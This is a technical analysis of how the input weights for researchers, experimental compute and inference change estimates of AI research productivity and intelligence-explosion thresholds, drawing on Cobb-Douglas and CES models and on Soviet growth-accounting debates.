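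If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's 2025 projections of its compute spending, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that models will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033. A simple extrapolation gives 2029.

In an appendix they add labor, with a Cobb-Douglas weight of 0.67 and a return to research of 0.95, both taken from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI. Assuming OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, they calculate that with labor included, halving the growth of compute would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

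The answer hardly depends on labor's weight. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, their formula gives 43%, and lowering labor's weight from 0.67 to 0.30 raises this only to 47%. This is because training compute affects capability directly in their model, whatever the weights within research effort, and staff grow too slowly to contribute much. The weight matters more for estimating the research-productivity residual, because research effort grows 2.25-fold a year with a labor weight of 0.67 and 3.3-fold with 0.30.

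Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a CES function instead. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve algorithms at an accelerating pace without extra hardware. An earlier Forethought report on the subject assumed an elasticity of 1, which the later essay describes as probably a bit too high.

| Account | Function | Labor's weight | Grounds |
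|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues, main model | Compute only | 0 | Plausibility and simplicity |
| Whitfill and colleagues, appendix | Cobb-Douglas | 0.67 | An estimate for OpenAI |
| Douglas and Verstyuk | Cobb-Douglas | 0.80 | Payroll share of US research organizations |
| Forethought | CES | 0.50 at the start | Assumption |

Forethought's author later defended equal weights by arguing that both inputs must be valuable at the margin, since labs pay researchers very high salaries and those researchers still ask for more compute. This argument rules out weights near 0 or 1 but gives little reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.3. Of the four weights in the table, only 0.50 falls within the 15% to 50% range consistent with Anthropic's accounts, and it is the upper limit of that range.

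### One lab with three elasticities

Suppose a lab starts with equal weights on staff and compute. If its compute then grows 1,000-fold, its staff tenfold and its algorithmic efficiency 100-fold, the return to research is 1.

Under Cobb-Douglas, research effort grows by the square root of 1,000 × 10, or 100-fold, leaving no residual. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, ρ is −0.43, compute's term in the CES function is 0.052 and labor's is 0.373. Raising their average, 0.212, to the power 1/ρ gives 37-fold growth. With the elasticity of 2.58 that Whitfill and Wu estimated for raw compute, the same steps give 354-fold growth.

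| Elasticity of substitution | Growth of research effort | Compute's weight at the end | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 37-fold | 12% | Rises 2.7-fold |
| 1 | 100-fold | 50% | No change |
| 2.58 | 354-fold | 94% | Falls to 0.28 of its old level |

An analyst could therefore use the same lab and starting weights to report either that AI research had become almost three times as productive or that it had lost nearly three quarters of its productivity. The possible range for growth in effort is wider still, from tenfold if staff and compute were perfect complements, because the lab would need more people to use the extra chips, to 505-fold if they were perfect substitutes.

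Measuring the weights at the end of the period also gives the wrong growth. If the true elasticity is 0.7, compute's weight is 12% by then, and a Cobb-Douglas function with that weight gives 17.5-fold growth, well below the true 37-fold. Using the starting weights gives 100-fold. Averaging the starting and ending weights gives 42-fold, which is much closer. With an elasticity of 2.58, the average gives 278-fold instead of the true 354-fold.

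US statistical agencies get even closer by averaging the weights of adjacent years, so each pair of weights covers only a small change in the mix of inputs. They don't need to know the elasticity. An analyst with reliable cost shares for every year could do the same for a lab, so fixed weights are mainly a substitute when those records are missing.

### When fixed weights do little harm

Jan Kmenta published a useful approximation to the CES function in 1967. In the notation used here, it is

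ln R ≈ a × ln L + (1 − a) × ln E + ½ × ρ × a × (1 − a) × [ln(E/L)]²

The first two terms are the Cobb-Douglas function, up to a constant. The third is approximately the error from assuming an elasticity of 1. It is zero if compute and staff have grown at the same rate, and it quadruples when the gap between their log growth doubles, because it depends on the square of that gap.

For ordinary economies, the error over one year is tiny. *CES and Related Production Functions* quotes an example by the economist Richard Nelson. Between 1947 and 1960, US capital grew about 3% a year faster than the labor force, and labor's share of income was about two thirds. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, so the third term is

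½ × (−1) × (2/3) × (1/3) × 0.03² = −0.0001

Annual growth would be 0.01 percentage points lower than under Cobb-Douglas. Nelson saw little to gain from the more complicated function.

His figure applies if the economist corrects the weights each year. If she keeps the 1947 weights until 1960, the gap between capital and labor grows to 0.39 log units and the error grows to 1.7% of output. This error is still small, but it is about 13 times the sum of the yearly errors.

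In AI research the gap opens faster. Compute growing 4.5-fold a year and staff growing 1.6-fold would raise compute per researcher 2.8-fold a year. Starting from equal weights, the exact CES function gives these errors:

| Years since the analyst measured the weights | True effort if the elasticity is 0.7 | True effort if the elasticity is 2.58 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% below Cobb-Douglas | 8% above |
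| 2 | 20% below | 36% above |
| 3 | 38% below | 91% above |

As a rough rule, for these two elasticities, Cobb-Douglas stays within about 10% as long as compute per researcher changes by less than threefold. If staff and experimental compute grow equally fast, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the ratio doesn't change and the Cobb-Douglas function is as good as any other.

Kmenta's formula can be inaccurate for large changes. In the 1,000-fold example, it gives a tolerable result of 32-fold growth at an elasticity of 0.7. At an elasticity of 2.58, it gives 507-fold growth when the true figure is 354-fold. The formula is more useful for checking whether an error is small than for correcting a large one.

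### Does compute put a ceiling on research?

If AI systems multiply research labor while compute stays fixed, an elasticity below 1 limits research effort to

(1 − a)^(1/ρ)

times its starting level, however many researchers the lab adds. Under Cobb-Douglas there is no such limit.

Forethought quotes Epoch AI's argument that the limit could come early. Epoch AI noted that there was no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so it used Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing. Forethought rounds the corresponding ρ to −0.4 and, with equal weights, gets a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Forethought's author had heard of economic estimates of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15.

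The starting weight can matter as much as the elasticity, as the ceilings below show in multiples of today's pace. Forethought treats the starting weight as less important.

| Elasticity (ρ) | Labor's weight 30% | Labor's weight 50% | Labor's weight 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (−1) | 1.4 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.71 (−0.4) | 2.4 | 5.7 | 16 |
| 0.83 (−0.2) | 6 | 32 | 256 |
| 0.87 (−0.15) | 11 | 102 | 1,620 |

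Compute is a much tighter constraint than assumed in the essay if the weight is 30%, which seemed a fair starting point for Anthropic, and a much looser one if the weight is 67%, the figure from Whitfill and colleagues.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research than in manufacturing. Studies of manufacturing usually observe labor per unit of capital varying by about a factor of two, while forecasts of automated research multiply labor by thousands or more. This objection is strong because, by Kmenta's formula, an elasticity of 0.7 lowers output by less than 3% relative to Cobb-Douglas when the ratio doubles, so even an excellent fit over that range is weak evidence about the ceiling.

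Estimates also tend to be higher over long periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms given many more workers can't use them well at first but eventually invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Forethought argues that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks. They might still need experiments to find out which reorganization works, in which case limited compute would slow the changes that are supposed to ease the compute constraint.

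The quality of researchers also matters, not just their number. Forethought cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo in which eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as a company's best instead of its median employee. A headcount misses this kind of improvement, but an analyst could count it as growth in effective labor without changing the elasticity. The ceiling would still apply, since it holds however large L becomes.

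The essay's top-ranked reason is that some routes to better AI may not need compute-heavy experiments. A lab might improve the software that lets a model use tools, or have its models generate better training data. In a CES function with a low elasticity of substitution, one scarce input can hold back all progress, but a lab needs only one route that avoids the shortage. The essay gives no measurements of how much progress any of these routes could produce, so the argument is hard to assess.

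His next most important reason is the ceilings. After talking to AI researchers about smaller experiments, better designs and stopping failed runs early, he considers a ceiling below ten implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, but this inference depends on the equal weights. With a labor weight of 30%, a ceiling of at least 30 requires an elasticity of about 0.90 or more, so someone who shares his intuition but takes the weights from Anthropic's budget should favor a value even closer to Cobb-Douglas.

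Even an elasticity of 0.83 gives noticeably different results from the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. With 1,000 times the labor and the same compute, the pace of research rises 32-fold under Cobb-Douglas and tenfold with an elasticity of 0.83. Forethought considers this range the early stage of an explosion, where the choice of elasticity makes little difference. The threefold gap may be tolerable in a scenario about explosive growth, but it is too large to ignore in an account of research productivity.

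A commenter on the essay used past growth to argue against a low elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. Compute for AI experiments had grown by around eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and labor at the frontier by perhaps three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, the commenter argued, one of them should have become a hard bottleneck during that time.

A numerical example makes this objection look serious. Suppose compute per researcher rose 32,000-fold, and compute and labor have equal weights today. An elasticity of substitution of 0.7 then implies that labor's weight was about 1% at the start, so doubling the number of researchers would have increased research effort by less than 1%. That is hard to believe, because a few people with new ideas about neural networks achieved so much in that period.

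Another commenter replied that compute had become vastly cheaper relative to labor, so we should expect labs to use more of it per person unless the two were perfect complements. We therefore can't infer how substitutable they are from the size of the increase without comparing it with the change in prices. This is correct, but the comparison may not support an elasticity of 0.7. If the relative price of compute fell 1,000-fold (an invented figure), that elasticity would predict a 126-fold rise in compute per researcher. With the same fall in price, a 32,000-fold rise would imply an elasticity of 1.5, unless technical change had favored one of the inputs.

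The essay accepts the objection for raw compute but considers it weaker for near-frontier experiments. The number of these experiments probably hasn't grown by orders of magnitude, because training runs grew too. Effective labor may have grown only tenfold, after allowing for lower-quality new hires and duplicated work. An elasticity of 0.7 would then give a believable history, in which labor's weight fell from 50% to 27% over the period and more staff would still be useful.

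But Forethought's essay also gives an argument against counting only near-frontier experiments. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and the essay reports no sign that it did. However, more researchers or better use of small experiments could have made up for the loss, so the argument is only suggestive.

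The first commenter also imagined a company with today's chips but only one slow researcher. If that company applied the same CES function with equal weights, it would conclude that unlimited labor could speed it up only about sixfold, which is absurd. The essay's author replied that one person can't use so many chips, so labor's weight at that company would be close to 1 rather than equal to compute's. This reply seems right, and it shows why a CES forecast needs a measured weight for a known year as well as an elasticity.

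### Soviet growth without market prices

Economists have had a similar argument about the Soviet economy, where planners decided how much to invest and what things cost. Hocke, Kyn and Wagener (1976), in *Production Functions Estimates for Soviet Industry and Some Implications*, point out that without markets, economists can't infer an input's marginal product from its price, such as a wage or interest rate. Economists studying the Soviet economy therefore had to assume weights or estimate them from quantities.

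Soviet output per worker grew by 5.8% a year in the 1950s but only 1.4% a year in 1980–87. Popov (2006), in *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy*, reproduces growth accounts by the economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer, with growth rates in percent a year. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Period | Output per worker | Capital per worker | Residual, elasticity 1 | Residual, elasticity 0.4 | Capital's implied weight, elasticity 0.4 |
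|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–59 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 64% |
| 1960–69 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 35% |
| 1970–79 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 18% |
| 1980–87 | 1.4 | 4.0 | −0.2 | 1.1 | 8% |

The residuals at an elasticity of 1 imply a capital weight of 0.4 in every period. In the 1950s, for example, capital contributes 0.4 × 7.4, or 3.0 points, leaving a residual of 2.8. With that weight, productivity growth falls until it is negative. Popov names Gomulka, Bergson and Ofer among the economists who used Cobb-Douglas functions. These economists blamed this decline on a growth model that depended on adding inputs and got little from technical progress.

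Weitzman's *Soviet postwar economic growth and capital labor substitution* (1970) offered the other explanation, as did Padma Desai a few years later. Popov summarizes it as steady technical progress combined with a low elasticity of substitution. As machines per worker increased, each additional machine added less output. With an elasticity of 0.4, a 1% increase in capital per worker raised output per worker by 0.64% in the 1950s and by less than 0.1% in the 1980s, while the residual barely changed.

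The two accounts imply different policies. If productivity growth was failing, the country needed better technology or management, and adding 1% more machines still raised output by 0.4%. If the elasticity was low, a strategy of accumulating capital would fail even with steady technical progress.

Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, favored the low elasticity. They found that the capital–output ratio had risen no faster in the Soviet Union than in market economies such as Japan and South Korea. In Popov's table, it rose by 1.6% to 2.9% a year in the Soviet Union in the postwar decades, against 2.3% to 3.2% in Japan and 2.8% to 3.7% in Korea. Heavy investment alone therefore couldn't explain why Soviet growth was so much worse.

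### An error in the time trend

In *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, Beare (2008) found a simple mistake in Easterly and Fischer's regression, and correcting it changed the results substantially. Saul (2017) explains the mistake in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, a set of slides on the dispute. Easterly and Fischer let technology grow at a different rate in each decade, but their equation also made the level of technology jump whenever the decade changed. Beare let the growth rate change without the jumps.

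| Version | Elasticity | Technical progress, 1950–59 | 1960–69 | 1970–79 | 1980–87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly and Fischer | 0.37 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Beare's correction | 0.75 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

The corrected rates look much like those from the Cobb-Douglas account, although the elasticity is still below 1. The correction made the standard errors much larger, so the new elasticity estimate isn't precise either.

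In *Reply to Brendan Beare*, Easterly and Fischer (2008) accepted the criticism as valid and helpful but maintained that a modified model still gave a low elasticity. Saul reports that this model, which used a smooth trend for technology, also showed strongly declining productivity growth. The low elasticity therefore has more support than the constant residual that had made it attractive.

The choice of data affects the estimated elasticity almost as much as the choice of equation. Saul's replications using the CIA's estimates of Soviet output, labor and capital give elasticities of 0.37 to 0.40. Replacing the output and labor series with the Conference Board's raises the elasticity to 0.69.

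### Why the Soviet figures fit both accounts

Hocke and colleagues saw this difficulty much earlier, in their work on Soviet industry from 1951 to 1970. They noted that if output slows while inputs keep growing steadily, slower technical progress and a low elasticity can usually explain the slowdown equally well. Central planning made growth so smooth that the logarithms of capital and labor had correlations of 0.998 or more with the calendar year. Replacing one explanation with the other therefore hardly worsened the fit of their regressions.

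Even with Cobb-Douglas functions, a higher weight on capital meant much slower technical progress. Progress was 3% to 3.3% a year when capital's weight was between 0.32 and 0.34, but 1.2% to 2% when it was between 0.45 and 0.6. Hocke and colleagues thought the lower weights were the most sensible, but could not confirm them from their data.

Their CES estimates were even less informative. Five of the six they took seriously put the elasticity between 0.50 and 0.65, with standard errors of 0.43 or more, and they could rule out neither Cobb-Douglas nor an elasticity of zero. The weights also depended too much on how labor was measured to be a good basis for a forecast. In one version, counting employees gave an elasticity of 0.17, and capital's weight fell from 61% in 1951 to 0.4% in 1970. Counting hours worked instead gave an elasticity of 0.56, and the weight fell only from 87% to 68%.

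Later studies didn't agree. Bairam (1990), in *Capital-Labour Substitution and Slowdown in Soviet Economic Growth*, found an elasticity below 1 for the whole economy and thought it was falling quickly. Bairam (1991), in *Elasticity of Substitution, Technical Progress and Returns to Scale*, concluded that the Cobb-Douglas function suited four of the five branches of industry he studied, all but food processing. An economist who borrows an elasticity has to check which level of the economy it describes, as does anyone who applies one lab's elasticity to the whole AI industry.

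Popov objects that a low elasticity itself needs an explanation. He attributes it to planners, who kept building new plants instead of replacing old equipment because replacement meant stopping production and missing the output target. Soviet industry retired 2% to 3% of its capital each year in the 1980s, compared with 4% to 5% in US manufacturing. By the late 1980s, about a quarter of industrial capital had no workers to operate it.

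Counting the idle machines at full value overstates the growth of useful capital, which can make a regression's estimate of the elasticity too low. Counting idle or obsolete chips at full value would cause the same problem in a lab account.

In *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, Allen blames the decline on disastrous investment decisions after the country had used up its surplus labor and on the diversion of research to the military, rather than on diminishing returns to capital. If he is right, a fixed-weight account that shows falling productivity is closer to the truth, even though the weight of 0.4 wasn't derived from market prices.

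Soviet capital per worker rose almost eightfold between 1950 and 1987. At the growth rates used above for a lab, compute per researcher would rise as much in two years. Fixed weights could therefore cause as much error for a lab in two years as they did for the Soviet economy in nearly four decades. Economists studying the Soviet Union had no comparable source of new weights, but a lab pays market salaries and rents chips, so its cost shares, though flawed, can provide them each year.

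## How much the residual moves when the weights change

Anthropic's accounts are compatible with a labor weight anywhere from 15% to 50%. How much the choice of weight within that range changes the residual depends on how differently staff and compute have grown.

### The weight moved times the growth gap

Give researchers L the weight a and experimental compute E the rest:

g(R) = a × g(L) + (1 − a) × g(E)

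If labor's weight rises by m, compute's has to fall by m, because the weights sum to 1. Subtracting the old equation from the new one gives

change in g(R) = m × [g(L) − g(E)]

The research-productivity residual is the growth of algorithmic efficiency minus the return to research times g(R). With a return of 1,

change in residual = m × [g(E) − g(L)]

Here g is growth in logarithms. Any other inputs whose weights stay the same drop out of the subtraction. When two inputs grow at the same rate, moving weight between them does not change the residual.

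Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If staff grows 2.5-fold and experimental compute 3.3-fold, their growth rates differ by 0.28 natural log units. Raising labor's weight from 30% to 70% therefore lowers the growth of effort by 0.4 × 0.28, or 0.11 log units, from about 3.0-fold to 2.7-fold a year.

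Headcount can overstate the growth of useful research labor, for example if new hires are less experienced. If quality-adjusted staff grows only 1.5-fold a year (an invented figure), the gap is 0.79, and the same change in weights lowers the growth of effort from 2.6-fold to 1.9-fold.

The table shows what happens to research productivity if algorithmic efficiency triples every year and the return to research is 1.

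| Labor's weight | Effort, staff up 2.5-fold | Research productivity | Effort, staff up 1.5-fold | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.2-fold | −5% | 2.9-fold | +2% |
| 30% | 3.0-fold | −1% | 2.6-fold | +15% |
| 50% | 2.9-fold | +4% | 2.2-fold | +35% |
| 70% | 2.7-fold | +10% | 1.9-fold | +58% |
| 100% | 2.5-fold | +20% | 1.5-fold | +100% |

If staff grows 2.5-fold, raising the weight on research labor from 15% to 50% moves the residual by only about 10%. At a weight of 50%, switching from headcount to quality-adjusted staff moves it by about 30%. An error in an input's growth rate changes the growth of effort by the error times the input's weight, so it can easily distort the residual more than an error in the weight itself.

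Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, reports that global AI compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If a lab's experimental compute grew at that rate and its staff grew 2.5-fold, a labor weight of 30% would give a 17% rise in research productivity instead of a 1% fall. Raising labor's weight to 70% would change that result by less than 2%, so the weights would hardly matter. However, global capacity is only a rough guide to the compute one lab uses for experiments.

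An appendix by Whitfill and colleagues contains the same product of two differences. Their forecast of the time horizon treats training and experimental compute as one total. The resulting error is proportional to the gap between the growth rates of the two kinds of compute, multiplied by a term that depends on each kind's share of the total and its return. The error is zero if the two grow at the same rate or if that term is zero.

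### Why the return to research comes out near one

Cunningham and colleagues instead use the growth rates to estimate the return to research. When algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate, the return is g(A) / g(R). They assume that algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute all triple each year, so effort also triples whatever the cost shares are, and the return is 1.

Rounding both growth figures to threefold makes fairly little difference. With the unrounded figures of 2.5-fold and 3.3-fold, the return is 0.99 if labor's weight is 30% and 1.10 if it is 70%. If quality-adjusted staff grew 1.5-fold instead, the return would rise from 1.15 to 1.71 over the same range of weights, and "near one" would be a less accurate description.

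This method leaves no research-productivity residual, because it sets the return so that effort explains all of the progress. To get a residual, an analyst has to estimate the return from other data, such as an earlier period. Otherwise the analyst uses the same growth in algorithmic efficiency both to set the return and to measure the residual.

The return also determines the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, which is 1 / (return × 6.5). Cunningham and colleagues put this threshold at 15% more research effort per ECI point, but a return of 1.71 lowers it to 9%. That is close to their estimate of AI's recent contribution, also about 9% per point. The estimate comes from Anthropic engineers' reports that Claude made them four times as productive, spread over the 16 ECI points gained since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high.

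But labor's weight also limits how much those engineers can add. If researchers become four times as productive and labor has a fixed weight of 70%, effort rises by a factor of 4^0.7, or 2.6, which is 6% per point. With a weight of 30%, the rise is less than 3% per point. Even if staff numbers grow slowly, labor's weight would have to exceed about 85% for the reported gain to reach the threshold.

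Their conclusion that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining therefore holds under most choices of weights. It is more sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress, for which they list estimates as high as tenfold a year. At that rate, and with slow staff growth, the required labor weight falls to about 57%. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

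In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gets a similar return, 1.07, by a different method. He divides efficiency growth of 0.92 log units a year by staff growth of 0.86. He measures efficiency mainly by the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance, rather than to train it.

Tadepalli deliberately divides by staff growth alone, which gives labor a weight of 100%, because his model leaves out experimental compute. This gives a return of 1.07, only slightly above the 1 that his model requires for progress to accelerate on fixed compute and staff. If experimental compute grows 3.3-fold a year, giving it a weight of more than 18% lowers the return below 1, and a weight of 70% lowers it to 0.84.

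*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the same concern about historical estimates in general. Labor and compute grew together, so progress attributed to better software may have depended on more compute. If compute stopped growing, the return could be lower than estimated.

### One input grows 100-fold

Staff and experimental compute differ much less from each other than either does from internal inference. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 100-fold rise in six months from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). That figure is for internal coding inference's share of research compute, not of all research spending, and OpenAI doesn't report the share itself.

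Suppose internal inference rose from 0.1% to 10% of a lab's research costs while its quantity grew 100-fold. (These shares are illustrative.) The growth is ln 100, or 4.6 log units, so each percentage point of weight adds almost 0.05 to the growth of effort:

| Weight on internal inference | Added to log growth of effort | As a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| First period, 0.1% | 0.005 | 1.005 |
| Last period, 10% | 0.46 | 1.58 |
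| Average of the two, 5.05% | 0.23 | 1.26 |
| Monthly averages, added up | 0.10 | 1.11 |

The third row is a Törnqvist index, which averages the shares at the start and end of a period, as statistical agencies do. The average avoids the two extremes, but six months is too long an interval when a share changes this fast. If inference had grown at a steady monthly rate, it would have been below 1% of costs for the first three months, but the two-point average treats it as about 5% throughout. Calculating the index for each month and adding up the results, which statisticians call chaining, cuts inference's contribution to 0.10.

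The 10% figure is hard to judge, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and those in the top tenth each used more than $7,000. The average was therefore at least $940 a day, or about $235,000 over 250 working days. If a researcher costs $1.2 million a year, like the average Anthropic employee, and labor's weight is 30%, inference makes up roughly 6% of research costs. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than its API prices.

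The share was still changing quickly. Willison (2026), describing OpenAI's chart, puts the median researcher's daily use at about $50 in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August. A weight measured in April would have been badly out of date by September.

The residual also depends on the unit used to measure the input. OpenAI reports that internal token use by AI agents grew about 22-fold over the six months to July, well below the 100-fold rise in inference's share of research compute, though the two figures may cover different groups of staff. If 22-fold were the right measure of the input, the Törnqvist contribution would fall from 0.23 to 0.16.

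A rising share for inference also leaves a smaller share for everything else. Suppose the lab's total budget and all prices stay the same, so it pays for the extra inference by cutting staff and experiments. In a chained account, inference adds 0.10 and the cuts subtract 0.10, so effort doesn't change. This makes sense for a lab that minimizes costs, because moving a dollar between inputs gains nothing at the margin. An account with first-period weights counts almost all of the loss from the cuts but very little of the gain from inference. Measured effort therefore falls by nearly 10% and, if algorithmic progress is unaffected, measured research productivity rises by about 10%.

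The lab presumably moved the money because its newer models did better work. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by writing effective AI labor as K × C^γ, where K is inference compute and C is capability. Existing estimates put γ at 0.15 to 0.3, so a model one ECI point better is equivalent to 16% to 35% more inference compute. With a weight of 10% on inference, each point raises research effort by 1.5% to 3%. An account that measures inference only in chip-hours leaves this improvement in the residual. By the same formula, better models alone would reach the 15% threshold only if inference made up at least half of research costs.

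### Acceleration that comes from old weights

An account with fixed weights can make research seem increasingly productive when only its inputs have grown faster. Suppose that each year a lab's staff and experimental compute triple and its internal inference compute grows 30-fold. Inference starts at 0.1% of research spending. Prices stay constant, so research effort grows at the same rate as spending. Suppose also that research productivity never changes and the return to research is 1, so algorithmic efficiency grows as fast as effort.

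| Year | Inference's share of costs at year-end | Growth of effort and algorithmic efficiency | Effort with the original weights | Apparent change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.03-fold | 3.01-fold | +1% |
| 2 | 9% | 3.27-fold | 3.01-fold | +9% |
| 3 | 50% | 5.46-fold | 3.01-fold | +81% |

With the original weights, research productivity seems to rise sharply in the third year because the lab is using far more of an input that is still counted as 0.1% of the total. An annual Törnqvist average is much more accurate, though its estimate of 5.9-fold growth in effort that year is slightly too high. Monthly averages would be more accurate still.

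The acceleration in algorithmic progress is real in this example, and it matters to anyone worried about how capable models will be next year. But the lab isn't getting more progress from the same inputs. If it ran out of chips for inference, growth would slow again, whereas a true rise in research productivity could continue.

When labs report their own acceleration, they often mix growth in compute with gains in researcher productivity. OpenAI says that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, along with heavier use of its coding agents. It also notes that its available compute has grown significantly since 2025 and that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with such measures. Without figures for how much compute and inference grew over the same period, we can't tell from the record how much more productive the researchers became.

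Accounts of capability can make a similar mistake. Todd warns in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one apparent sign of acceleration may come from an unusually large increase in training compute that can't continue. In the earlier ECI example, training compute grew 4.5-fold in a year and the residual was equivalent to 2.2 times the compute. If compute actually grew ninefold and the index rose accordingly, an analyst who still assumed 4.5-fold growth would report a residual of about 4.5-fold. The analyst would have the right weight for compute, but half the apparent algorithmic progress would come from compute growth they had missed.

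### Reporting a range

With two inputs, an analyst needs to calculate the residual only at the lowest and highest plausible labor weights, because every weight in between gives a result between those two. With three inputs, the highest and lowest residuals lie at corners of the range of allowed weights. The weights and growth rates also have to cover the same people and machines. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that leaving researchers in adjacent fields out of the labor count distorts the return to research unless both groups grew at the same rate, which is also the condition the sensitivity rule gives.

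It also helps to report the weight at which the residual changes sign. With a return of 1, that labor weight is

[g(E) − g(A)] / [g(E) − g(L)]

If staff grew 2.5-fold, compute 3.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the break-even weight is 34%. The analyst could report that research productivity changed by between −5% and +4% for labor weights from 15% to 50%, and that it rose only if labor's weight was above 34%. If quality-adjusted staff grew 1.5-fold, the range is +2% to +35% and the break-even weight is 12%, so research productivity rose at every weight from 15% to 50%, though the size of the increase is uncertain.

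Before claiming acceleration, an analyst should calculate the whole series with first-period, last-period and chained weights. If the residual speeds up only with first-period weights, the most likely reason is that spending has shifted toward the fastest-growing input.

Varying only the weights gives too narrow a range if the growth rates are also uncertain. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for algorithmic progress in language models is 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year. With labor's weight fixed at 30% and staff growing 2.5-fold, the change in research productivity could be anywhere from −41% to +108% from this uncertainty alone. Whitfill and colleagues derive a rate of 3.5-fold from METR's time horizon, with an interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

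Tadepalli draws several uncertain quantities together at random 200,000 times and recalculates his results each time. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in whether his model produces an explosion, compared with 11% for the growth of research inputs. An analyst could draw the input weights in the same way. Tadepalli warns that the share of draws with a given outcome isn't that outcome's probability, because he chose the distributions to span the published evidence. The warning applies at least as strongly to weights, because the labs' accounts don't show whether a labor weight of 20% is more or less likely than one of 45%.
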